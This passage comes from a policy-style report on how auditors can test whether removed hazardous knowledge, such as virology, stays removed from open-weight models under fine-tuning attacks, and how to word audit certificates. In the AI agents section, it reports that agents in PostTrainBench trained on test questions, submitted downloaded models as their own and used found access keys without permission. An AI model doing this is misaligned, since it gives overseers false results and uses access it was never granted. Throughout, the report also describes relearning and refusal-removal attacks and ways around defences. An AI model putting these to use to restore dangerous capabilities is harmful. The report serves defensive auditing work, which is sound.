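The three methods ranked in the same order at every attack length, but the short attacks were a poor guide to how much each model would eventually recover. After one pass, the copy with deleted weights performed almost as poorly as the model that had never seen the biographies, but after ten passes it could complete three-quarters of a passage. The forecast was too low for each of the three slower models because their recovery sped up. For RMU, the forecast exceeded the maximum possible score because the model was already scoring close to it.

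The attack's data included the forgotten biographies, so a rising score late in a long attack partly reflects new learning. By the tenth pass (last row), even the untrained model, which had not been trained on the biographies before the attack, could complete more than a third of a passage. Comparing the other models with this one helps to separate new learning from knowledge that remained after removal. The copy with deleted weights scored 0.318 after five passes, and by interpolation the untrained model would have needed about nine to reach the same score. On this measure, the knowledge left in the copy reduced the training the attacker needed by a little under half. However, deleting the weights also reduced the copy's general ability score to 0.405, against 0.593 for the untrained model.

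An auditor can check a forecasting method before relying on it by fitting a curve to the first tenth of an attack, predicting the rest and comparing the prediction with what happened. If the forecast fails inside the tested range, there is no reason to trust it outside that range. This check can't detect a curve that stays flat for the whole run and rises afterwards.

Running a promising attack for longer is often better than forecasting what a longer run would do, since the extra length costs little compared with the search. At $700 a run on a trillion-parameter model, making the best attack ten times longer would cost $7,000, about 3% of the $210,000 for a random search of 300 runs. The longer run would take about 12 hours on 216 processors. An auditor can therefore match most attackers in the length of a few runs, but it has no similarly cheap way to cover the attacks it left out of the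 search.

### Six defences under longer training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested how longer training affects defences against harmful fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each defended copy under three training settings, for a total of 72 runs. They also ran 24 attacks on undefended models for comparison. Each of the 96 runs lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers evaluated the model at 21 points during the run. An automated judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured its general ability.

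All 72 defended copies were more harmful at the end than at release, with rises from 0.022 to 0.520 and an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B under the most aggressive setting, the defences made almost no difference by the end. The six defended copies finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The attacks did not always produce a useful model. One defence, VAA, trains a model more on the safety examples it forgets most easily. When the researchers attacked a copy of Qwen3-8B protected by VAA under the most aggressive setting, its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An auditor who measured harmfulness only at the end of such a run would miss the peak.

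VAA on Zephyr-7B was the one clear exception, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout under all three settings. But the protected model started with a general ability score of 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended model, so a developer would have given up a lot of general ability for the protection. Each combination had only one run, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether this defence would survive a longer attack.

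They attribute the erosion to the design of these defences. They reviewed fifteen and found that each was designed to resist a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. After release, an attacker can exceed those limits.

Zloczower and colleagues didn't measure whether early results predict later ones, and their runs are poorly suited to testing this because the training built up gradually over the first tenth of each run. A low score after 100 steps might therefore reflect the slow start, and an attack planned for only 100 steps could have done more damage. They report that harmfulness usually rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended models. Stopping after 1,125 steps would thus have shown that most of the defences fail, though not necessarily how badly.

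All of these runs tested refusals, not removed knowledge. One of the six defences was originally designed to unlearn the WMDP-Bio material, but the researchers adapted it to suppress harmful answers. Refusals are easier to undo than knowledge removal, so a model that lacks the knowledge might stay at a low score for much longer. Repeating the same 9,000 examples might also do less for such a model than adding new documents would. The study is good evidence against trusting a single stopping point, but its step counts are a poor guide to how long filtered knowledge would take to restore.

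### The UK institute's warning about cheap tests

AISI has found a related problem in tests of AI agents' abilities. It warned in its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, that tests with small computing budgets can understate these abilities, including hacking. MLex covered the briefing on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI had already argued for larger budgets in hacking tests in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular.

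The budget in these tests is the number of tokens an agent may generate while working on a task. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimated how long a hacking task, measured by the time a human would need, the best models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about two hours to 14. With the larger budget, the estimate also rose about 60% more steeply across models released over the past year.

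AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on the model's ability. The same reasoning applies to a recovery curve, but the size of AISI's gains doesn't, because AISI gave the models more time to work and did not retrain them. The gains were largest in fields such as coding, where an agent can check its own work. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Biology is probably closer to the health questions for an attacker who can't test answers in a laboratory.

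The warning applies more directly after an attack has succeeded. Auditors usually score a retrained model on multiple-choice questions, which it answers in a few tokens. An attacker could let the same model work on one problem for millions of tokens, so a modest WMDP-Bio score may understate how much help the model could give.

Even for ordinary tests, AISI lists predicting the results of expensive test runs from cheap ones as an open question, and says it is developing methods to do so. An auditor of removed knowledge has a harder problem because it must also predict the effect of more training.

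### Zero information and recovery in one update

A proven lower limit on recovery time that holds for every attack in the family would spare the auditor from extrapolating. Deeb and Roger's condition for removal is that the weights contain no information about the forbidden answers. In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that this condition cannot guarantee slow recovery by itself, although it would seem to leave an attacker with a lot of work to do.

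Their proof uses a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is always equal to x, and the model's output is a × x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 whatever the input, and nobody can learn anything about the answer from it. The mutual information is exactly zero. When an attacker trains the model on correct examples, its error is

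½(a − 1)².

At a = 0 the slope of this curve is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, where the model gives the right answer every time. A guarantee based only on zero information would have to cover this model, so it could never set the minimum number of updates needed for recovery above one.

Adding a second weight, b, so that the output is a × b × x, shows that the information a model contains is a poor guide to how fast it recovers. If a = 0, the model outputs 0 for every input and contains no information about the answer, whatever the value of b. With b = 1, it recovers in one update, as before. With b = 0, changing either weight alone has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero and the model never recovers under this kind of training.

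Information is a measure of what somebody can learn from the model as it stands. Recovery time depends on how the model's answers change when training changes its weights, and two models with identical answers can differ in this. Rosati and colleagues saw this difference in BERT-Tiny, a small language model, after an unlearning procedure. They rewrote its weights without changing its answers, much as in their re-test of the *Deep Ignorance* model, and its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. They made that comparison only once, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

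Rosati and colleagues say that filtering or unlearning can still slow an attack despite the theorem, but that a guarantee needs further assumptions connecting the removal to how the attack proceeds. Their one-weight model is about as easy to attack as a model could be, because the input already contains the answer and training only has to let it through, whereas knowledge of virology could not be restored by changing one number in one step.

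Absence does still guarantee something about the attacker's data. Let Y be a set of arbitrary facts, such as the random birth years that Deeb and Roger used, and let D be the data for the attack. The attacked model A(θ, D) comes only from the released weights, the data and some unrelated randomness. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(A(θ, D); Y) ≤ I((θ, D); Y).

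If the weights and the data together contain no information about Y, the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of computing can produce the facts. The attacker then has to supply them, even if teaching them to the model takes very few updates. This protection is limited because attackers can find much of the biology in published papers and can work out some dangerous facts from harmless ones, which they can't do with random birth years.

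### Guarantees that do limit the attack

In a February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues try to guarantee slow training directly. Training has to take small steps where a model's error changes sharply in response to its weights. In the standard theory, the number of steps grows with the square root of this sharpness even with the best of the usual training methods, so making the error surface 10,000 times sharper would require about 100 times as many steps. Their defence, SpecDef, sharpens the surface by amplifying parts of a few layers and adding other layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers.

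The defence worked well against attackers who did not adapt to it. At its higher strengths, every attack on an unlearned copy of Llama-3.1-8B wrecked the model within about 20 steps, leaving biology scores mostly near or below guessing. The defence itself changed general test scores by at most about one percentage point, and applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. The ten earlier defences tested against relearning all failed once the training settings were varied.

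The same paper proves a limit on this protection. If the defence amplifies the weights by a factor M, an attacker who understands it can reduce the factor to M^(1/k) by making the model k times larger. A factor of 10,000 falls to 100 in a model twice the size and to 10 in one four times the size. The attacker's costs rise in proportion to k, but the developer has to square M to make the attacker double k. In the experiments, once the researchers made a model large enough, its biology score recovered within a few steps. They argue that the limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

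Such a guarantee covers an attacker who fine-tunes the model without understanding the defence. It may be enough to stop a company from accidentally undoing a safeguard, a goal that Rosati and colleagues treat as separate from security. It doesn't cover the well-funded team described in the certificate, which could afford a model four times as large and would probably have read the paper.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a defence that prepares a model for longer attacks by training it against simulated attacks of many steps. It reuses each simulated attack to reduce computation. Like the six defences in *A Few Steps Further*, PATCHER protects refusals. After an attack with one harmful dataset, 18% of the requests on a standard test succeeded, compared with 56% for the next best method. With another dataset, the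 figures were 71% and 76%. The paper's theory bounds the error in the defender's training signal, but the bound loosens as the real attack outlasts the simulated one, and the theory gives no minimum recovery time.

### When the same attack costs less

Even a perfect estimate of robust recovery time would cover only the attacks possible when it was made. Attackers can wait for cheaper processors, more efficient training methods or better help from AI. If the cost of a given recovery falls by a factor of g each year, an attack that costs C₀ at release costs C₀/gᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to an attack that costs $1 million at release, using two illustrative rates.

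| Years after release | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $330,000 | $170,000 |
| 2 | $110,000 | $28,000 |
| 3 | $37,000 | $4,600 |

At the faster rate, the cost of an attack that needs a well-funded team on release day would fall within a lone professional's $10,000 budget during the third year, and would reach a hobbyist's $1,000 in a little under four years. At the slower rate, it would take a little over six years to reach $1,000.

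If the cost of an attack falls threefold a year, an attacker with $1 million in two years' time could run an attack that would cost $9 million today. At the sixfold rate, the figure is $36 million. To test a single model against that attacker before release, the US center would need at least nine times its estimated annual computing budget.

Both rates are assumptions about the cost of AI training in general, not measurements of relearning. The cost of relearning could fall more slowly than these rates imply. Some of the progress in training comes from better model designs, which don't help an attacker working with weights published years ago. Processor rents can also rise, as they did during 2026. And the cost of collecting specialist documents or paying biologists depends little on the price of an H100.

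The cost of skilled labour may fall faster than the cost of computing. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the research organisation GovAI describes filtering as something that slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but fine-tuning on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans restored part of the missing ability. GovAI notes that such work "has historically taken time and skill". Coding agents could reduce the need for both, and staff made up over half of the estimated $2.2 million cost of attacking a trillion-parameter model.

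Attackers may also have a shorter wait for a rival model that still has the knowledge. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

A steady yearly rate also misses sudden drops. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models in August 2025, and the rewriting that made one of them learn faster appeared 14 months later, which no trend in processor prices would have predicted.

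## Ways for an auditor to obtain more compute, time and skill

An auditor that can't match a well-funded attacker on its own may be able to get compute, time and skill from elsewhere. Developers have large clusters and experienced staff, outside researchers may think of attacks the auditor missed, and AI agents can do some of the routine work. The table compares six ways of getting this help.

| Source of help | What the auditor gains | Main cost | Main risk |
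|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the attack and outsiders review it | Skill, compute and private data | Reviewers' time | The developer is testing its own product |
| The developer pays for computing that the auditor controls | Compute, and some time | Perhaps 1% of the cost of training | The auditor comes to depend on the developer's money |
| Prizes and contests | Skill and a wider range of attacks | Prize money and hosting | Entrants keep or leak a working attack |
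| Shared tools and pooled audits | Skill, data and compute | Coordination | Attackers use the same tools |
| The removed material | Stronger attacks for the same compute | Secure storage | The material leaks |
| AI agents | Skill and working hours | Under $60 for a ten-hour task on a small model | Agents cheat, and attackers have them too |

### Letting the developer run the attack

The people who trained a model usually know best how to retrain it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, attacked the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They also trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser, because browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. In some of the problems, the model had to find errors that another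 AI model had inserted into laboratory procedures. This was the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts.

The attacked model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical know-how that rarely appears in print. It scored lower than o3 on the other three biology tests, and it still found fewer errors in procedures than the experts did. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attack had not brought the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

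This test measured how dangerous the model could become, not whether removed knowledge would stay removed. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The attack did not restore the filtered documents, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring them might have made the model more capable. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser.

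OpenAI's researchers looked for an effect of halving the biology data. After the same training to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The researchers suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little in the short term by training gpt-oss on more biology. But the tests may not have covered the knowledge that gpt-oss was missing, in which case they could not show the effect of restoring it either.

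### What METR could and could not check

METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and results but ran no attack of its own. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial attack on o4-mini, then met them to answer questions. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's guidelines allowed only recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which probably ruled out searching at length for better attacks or collecting new expert data.

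According to METR, OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight, probably because it considers one only partly addressed. METR had marked six as urgent, including four about strengthening the attack, and OpenAI carried out all four. The procedures with inserted errors, for example, were OpenAI's response to a request for training data closer to one of the main tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, who also included SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The 11 included nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent.

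METR considers one urgent recommendation unresolved, the request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the attacked model came to these thresholds, or whether a slightly stronger attack would have pushed it past them.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria.

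Under this arrangement, OpenAI supplied a leading reinforcement-learning system, private data and staff who had used both before, which few auditors could match. The reviewers also commented early enough to make the attack stronger. But OpenAI chose the kind of attack, decided when to stop and judged the result, all while preparing to release the model. Reviewers are less likely to notice an attack that nobody tried than a weak step in one they are shown.

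An auditor could keep much of the benefit of using the developer's team, and regain some independence, by securing the right to publish before the work starts and running a small sample of its own attacks. If one of those attacks beats the developer's best result, the developer's search was inadequate. The auditor could also give the team a disguised copy of the model protected only by RMU, an unlearning method that is easy to reverse. If the team fails to restore the knowledge in that copy, it probably didn't try hard enough on the real model.

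### Computing that the developer pays for

A developer could instead pay for the computing and leave the attacks to the auditor. This would cost little compared with training. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and 1% of that is 21,000 GPU-hours, or about $59,000 at $2.80 an hour. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so an attack that trains on as much text as the heaviest ones in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 26 GPU-hours at the same low efficiency. The 21,000 GPU-hours would cover about 800 such attacks. If the auditor chose the settings for each attack at random and all 800 failed, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.4% of the settings in its range work.

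The same percentage of training compute covers fewer attacks on a larger model. Training a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take an estimated 4.1 million GPU-hours, and 1% of that would cover only 164 attacks at 250 GPU-hours each. That is enough to rule out that more than about 1.8% of attack settings work. The runs would take just under eight days on the 216 processors that such a model needs, or half as long on twice as many. The auditor can therefore save some time by spending more, but still needs time to study each batch of results before choosing the next attacks.

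If the auditor runs its attacks on the developer's own cluster, the developer could watch them and adjust the model to resist those particular attacks. Using an account with an independent cloud provider avoids this, provided that the provider can store the model securely. The version from before unlearning and any copy in which an attack has succeeded need the most protection, because the developer is about to publish the unlearned version anyway.

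The developer should also commit the money before the tests begin and pay it regardless of the results. Even then, an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. That incentive would be weaker if every developer paid into a common fund, in proportion to its training compute, and the fund assigned the auditors. Such a fund would need either a law or an agreement among competitors. Extra compute also won't help an auditor whose staff don't know which attacks to try.

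### Prizes and contests

Prizes can bring in skilled people whom an institute couldn't hire. They also bring in people who don't share the auditor's habits, which is valuable when the most likely mistake is to overlook a whole kind of attack.

The prize has to be large enough to cover the risk of losing. Suppose that 1% of settings work on a trillion-parameter model, so a team searching at random expects to spend about $70,000 on computing. If five equally good teams compete for a single prize, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the prize would have to exceed $350,000 for entering to make financial sense, without counting anyone's time. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the figure is under $50,000. If the organisers gave entrants free computing, they could offer a smaller prize and attract students and small groups who couldn't risk the money.

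A prize is unlikely to exceed what a determined buyer would pay. A well-funded team that would have to spend $2.2 million to develop its own attack on a trillion-parameter model might pay nearly that much for one that works. But selling to such a buyer could be a serious crime, and most researchers wouldn't want to do it or know how. They are more likely to publish the attack to build their reputations, and if they do so after the model is released, everyone gets the attack for free. A contest can make early disclosure more attractive by giving winners public credit while delaying publication of the details.

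Developers can use the results of a contest held after release to improve their next model, but they can't recall the current one. If the contest is held before release, entrants shouldn't be allowed to download the weights, because one of them could publish the model early or keep a copy with the removed knowledge restored. Entrants could instead submit training jobs to a secure cluster and receive only the scores.

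Another option is an open contest on a harmless subject. The developer could use the same method to remove a model's knowledge of a subject such as medieval history, publish the resulting model and pay whoever restores the most knowledge. The model should have learned the subject in its original training, since Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look stronger on facts inserted later. A method that fails on history would probably fail on virology too. Success on history would be weaker evidence, because the method might remove one subject more thoroughly than another.

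An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone unless there is a record of how hard people tried to recover it. A secure cluster would automatically record the number of runs and how much they differed. If fifty teams make ten runs each but most start from the same public tool, the 500 runs may test only a few dozen distinct attacks.

### Shared tools and pooled work

Institutes can get more from their existing budgets by dividing up the search. If 1% of attack settings recover the removed knowledge, an institute that can run 100 random trials has a 63% chance of finding such a setting. Three such institutes that share their results have a 95% chance. The benefit could be larger if their staff have different backgrounds and search different ranges, or smaller if they duplicate each other's runs, as they probably would without a plan.

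Data is harder to pool. A government may be unable to show a foreign partner the questions it wrote with its weapons scientists, and each additional copy of a dangerous dataset could leak. Institutes could instead share attack settings and scores, and each could test the restored models on its own private questions.

Public toolkits such as TAMPERBENCH let a small evaluator run attacks that specialists designed, but attackers can run them too. Chen and colleagues, who published the code for their work on unlearning, acknowledge that studies of relearning could inform people trying to restore hazardous content. They used only public benchmarks and released no model with restored hazardous abilities. Wallace and colleagues argued that their paper was safe to publish because it described the attack only in general terms. They kept the attacked weights private.

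A toolkit's software for running hundreds of trials, checking whether the model still works and correcting for lucky scores helps auditors most, because they have to justify a negative result. A list of settings that work against a particular model helps attackers most, because they need only one success and could use the list to skip the search. Auditors could publish the software and share the settings privately, though this would slow down honest researchers outside the group.

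### Giving the auditor the removed material

Better information can replace some of the compute. In their August 2026 tests with invented authors, Chen and colleagues also compared kinds of training data for the attack. The table shows three copies treated with RMU and two comparison models that never saw the forgotten biographies. Scores are again the share of a forgotten passage that the model completed word for word, here after one pass through the attack's data. The "kept" biographies are those the model was supposed to remember.

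| Model | Before the attack | Kept biographies only | Forgotten biographies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, 1 billion parameters | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.420 | 0.701 |
| RMU, 1 billion parameters, another copy | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.461 |
| RMU, 3 billion parameters | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |
| Never saw them, 1 billion parameters | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Never saw them, 3 billion parameters | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

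Chen and colleagues conclude that access to the forgotten examples makes an attack strong. Adding them to the kept biographies made a large difference to all three RMU copies, though it lengthened the attack by only about a ninth. On the first copy, the forgotten biographies alone recovered more than the kept ones did, using about a ninth as much text and so roughly a ninth of the compute.

On the other two copies, however, the forgotten biographies alone did almost nothing, perhaps because a single pass through such a small collection gives the model little training. An equal mixture of forgotten and kept biographies, which was also small, raised the second copy's score only to 0.087. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack needs the kept biographies or would work as well with more passes through the forgotten ones. Paraphrasing the forgotten biographies left the score at 0.037, so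 an auditor should ask for the original documents instead of summaries.

The tests used small models and invented people, and answers scored higher for matching the exact wording. Paraphrases might work better in a real attack than they did here, because someone planning a weapon needs to understand the biology, not recite a paper.

The auditor can also use the removed material to score an unlearned model without attacking it. Chen and colleagues' score, FRAG, estimates which weights matter more for the forgotten text than for the kept text, then measures how far the unlearning changed those weights and spared the others. It requires the original model and samples of both kinds of text. On the 1-billion-parameter model it took 25 seconds, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack. Across 30 unlearned models, attacks tended to recover less from those with higher scores (a rank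 correlation of −0.78, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite). FRAG distinguishes poorly between methods such as RMU and NPO, which make small changes throughout the model. An auditor with ten models could use it to decide which to attack first, but would still need to run the attacks.

### Reviving old knowledge or teaching it again

In the short attacks, almost all of the recovered knowledge must have still been in the weights, rather than learned from the documents used in the attack. The last two rows of the table show that models that had never seen the forgotten biographies barely improved after the same training, reaching 0.070 and 0.075, while the RMU copies reached between 0.461 and 0.810. Long attacks also taught the untrained model a good deal, so a developer could more plausibly object that they don't show whether the removal worked.

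*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar comparison after retraining on five forgotten samples. Models unlearned with two methods, SSD and POUR-D, reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than models properly retrained without it. A third method, SCRUB, also allowed quick recovery, but its models scored 0% on the material they were supposed to keep.

An auditor of a large model will rarely have a version that was never trained on the removed material. The auditor can instead use Deeb and Roger's method, which trains the model on half of the removed documents and tests it on facts that appear only in the other half and are unrelated to those in the first.

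A filtered model has no old knowledge to revive, so any successful attack teaches it the subject. This is still a fair test, because an attacker doesn't care where the knowledge comes from, but a real attacker would first have to find the material. The auditor should therefore run its best attack both with and without the removed material. A large difference would show that much of the protection depends on attackers not having the documents, and the auditor could then judge how hard those documents are to find.

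For filtered models, the developer also has to sort the removed documents first, because the auditor needs only the small hazardous part. The documents that the *Deep Ignorance* keyword filter removed could amount to around 40 billion tokens, well over a hundred times as much text as the heaviest attacks used, and most of that text is harmless. The hazardous selection is itself a guide to dangerous biology and may need as much protection as a restored model.

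### AI agents as attackers

AI agents could supply the skill that auditors find hardest to hire. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents carry out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In each task, an agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a model's score on one test. The agent had to find its own data, write its own code and choose its own training method. The 28 tasks paired each of four models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests.

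The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%. The raw models scored 7.5%, and their developers' official versions scored 51.1%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the raw models to 18.1% without any training, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected form.

Agents did best on narrow tasks with a clear score. One trained a model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for the official version. The agents did badly on graduate-level science questions, which are closer to what a relearning attack has to achieve. Almost all the models they trained scored below the 25% expected from guessing, though one reached 33%, two points above the official version. As of March 2026, there was little evidence that an agent working alone could teach a model a difficult subject in ten hours.

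The scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists 32.9% on the same benchmark for the Meta-Train agent framework running GLM-5.2, from a family of open-weight models. In March, the earlier GLM 5 had scored 13.9% with a general-purpose framework. The two frameworks differ, so the better model accounts for only part of the gain. Small agents still lag. *AutoTrainess* (2026) tried Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, and found its performance at this work subpar. An attacker who wants to keep an agent on private hardware may therefore need enough processors to run a large model.

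Running an AI agent costs little compared with paying salaries. Rank and colleagues estimate up to $30 of GPU time per task. Fees for the best agent would add $21 to $27 per task, if the $600 to $750 they quote covers all 28 tasks. At that rate, 300 ten-hour attempts on a small model would cost about $17,000, while five years of specialist work costs a public institute $1.75 million. GPU time would cost far more for a trillion-parameter model, but the agent's fees needn't rise much.

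Agents also cheat, and this is a bigger problem for auditors than for attackers. In the PostTrainBench runs, some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. Some used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. An attacker saves money if an agent finds a downloadable model with the missing knowledge. In an audit, however, swapping the model or training on the test would look like a successful attack, and a sound removal would fail. The auditor therefore has to keep the final questions out of the agent's reach and confirm that the submitted weights came from the model under audit.

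Whether AI agents help the auditor or the attacker more depends on which attacker the certificate covers. A well-funded attacking team already has about ten specialists, so agents add relatively little to its skill. An institute that can spare only two or three people gains more, since each of them could supervise dozens of experiments. The institute may also be able to arrange access to leading closed models for work their providers would normally refuse, whereas an attacker may have to use an open-weight agent or disguise what the work is for. Agents therefore probably narrow the gap between such an institute and a well-funded attacker.

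Capable AI agents would help a hobbyist far more than an experienced auditor, so they reduce the auditor's advantage over attackers with little skill. Even a short wait can give an attacker a much better agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

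## Writing a certificate that states its limits

An auditor will usually search with fewer resources than a well-funded attacker has, even with a developer's computing power and a team of AI agents. The auditor still has to sign a statement about the model, and whether that statement is true depends on its wording.

An auditor can know from the results of its tests that particular kinds of attack, up to a stated budget, restored no more than a stated amount of the knowledge. No set of tests can support the claim that the knowledge has been removed, because that claim covers every attack anyone could ever make.

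A third wording, "the model resists attacks costing up to $30,000", is too broad, though the budget makes it look bounded. It covers every attack within that budget, including ones the auditor never thought of. For example, the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 10,000 steps of the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran. A claim that they resist 10,000 steps of any fine-tuning would have been disproved about six months later, when other researchers found a much faster attack.

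Rosati and colleagues use the word "certificate" more strictly, for a proven lower limit on the number of updates an attack needs. They call the limit attack-relative if it holds for one fully specified attack, and robust if it holds for every attack in a family. A bounded certificate is weaker than either because it reports test results without proving a limit. Its wording should therefore include terms like "tested" and "restored", and avoid "guaranteed" and "resistant".

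### What the certificate has to contain

Casper and colleagues note that developers' data filtering is hard to compare because the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much compute the filtering took. A certificate with similar gaps would be just as hard to use. The table lists the entries a certificate needs.

| Entry | What to state | Mistake it prevents |
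|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fingerprint of the exact weights file | Applying the result to an altered copy |
| Attacks | Each kind, with the number of runs | Taking 300 runs of one attack for a broad search |
| Compute | Total GPU-hours and the longest single run | Taking many short attacks for a long one |
| Staff | Number of people, their experience and days worked | Crediting the model for the testers' inexperience |
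| Data | Sources, and whether they included the removed documents | Overrating a defence that faced poor training data |
| Success threshold | The test, the limit and the date the auditor set them | Choosing a limit after seeing the scores |
| Comparison model | Scores of the original model and of a weakly unlearned copy after the same attacks | Relying on attacks that never work |
| Attacks not tried | Known kinds that the auditor left out | Assuming that the search covered them |

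The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if any weight changes. This matters because Rosati and colleagues rewrote a model's weights so that it recovered faster but still gave the same answers. A developer who compresses or rewrites a model after the audit is releasing a version the auditor has not tested.

Rosati and colleagues say that recovery results are hard to interpret unless researchers report the optimizer, which weights the attack trained, the form of those weights and the tuning effort. But if the certificate's entry on attacks listed every failed setting, an attacker would know which ones to skip. The auditor could put the settings in a confidential annex for the regulator and publish only the annex's fingerprint, so that any later change to the annex could be detected.

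In the entry on staff, an auditor could adapt the evaluator skill levels defined in the European standard EN 17640 instead of calling its own staff "experienced". The standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), also estimates the work each task requires.

The certificate also needs to describe the attacker that the developer or regulator wants the model to withstand. Otherwise, few readers could tell whether 10,000 GPU-hours is a lot.

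### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, from smartcards to firewalls. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme builds on it, according to Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026).

The scheme's evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), rates an attack by adding up points for five factors:

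- Elapsed time scores from 0 for up to a day to 19 for more than six months. It includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- Expertise scores from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields.
- Knowledge of the product scores from 0 for public information to 11 for secrets that only a few people know.
- Window of opportunity scores from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access that is difficult to get.
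- Equipment scores from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment.

A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High.

One of the manual's examples is a numeric access code with at least four digits, all different. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible codes. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so guessing takes about 42 hours on average, and the attack scores 1 point. This estimate depends on counting the possible codes, and nobody can count the ways to retrain a model.

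Under the scheme, the developer chooses a level of attacker strength, and the evaluator attacks the product at that level. If an attack within the level succeeds, the product fails. If the evaluator finds a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, the product can still pass, and the weakness counts as a "residual vulnerability". The highest level covers attackers rated High, so the scheme never certifies a product against attackers rated Beyond High.

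Even the residual vulnerabilities give an incomplete picture of what a stronger attacker could do. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's scheme, requires evaluators to report only those that an attacker one level above the level tested could exploit. It explains that evaluators typically won't recognise weaknesses that take a much stronger attacker to exploit. An auditor of removed knowledge has the same limitation, but it should report every successful attack it finds, however expensive, because the cost may soon fall.

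### Scoring a relearning attack

The illustrative attack on a trillion-parameter model took ten specialists six months and cost about $2.2 million. Assuming the attack works, the table scores it for the team that develops it, a second team that copies the published settings, and someone who uses a restored model that another person hosts online.

| Factor | First team | Second team | User of a hosted copy |
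|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months: 17 | Under a week: 1 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Experts in two fields: 8 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
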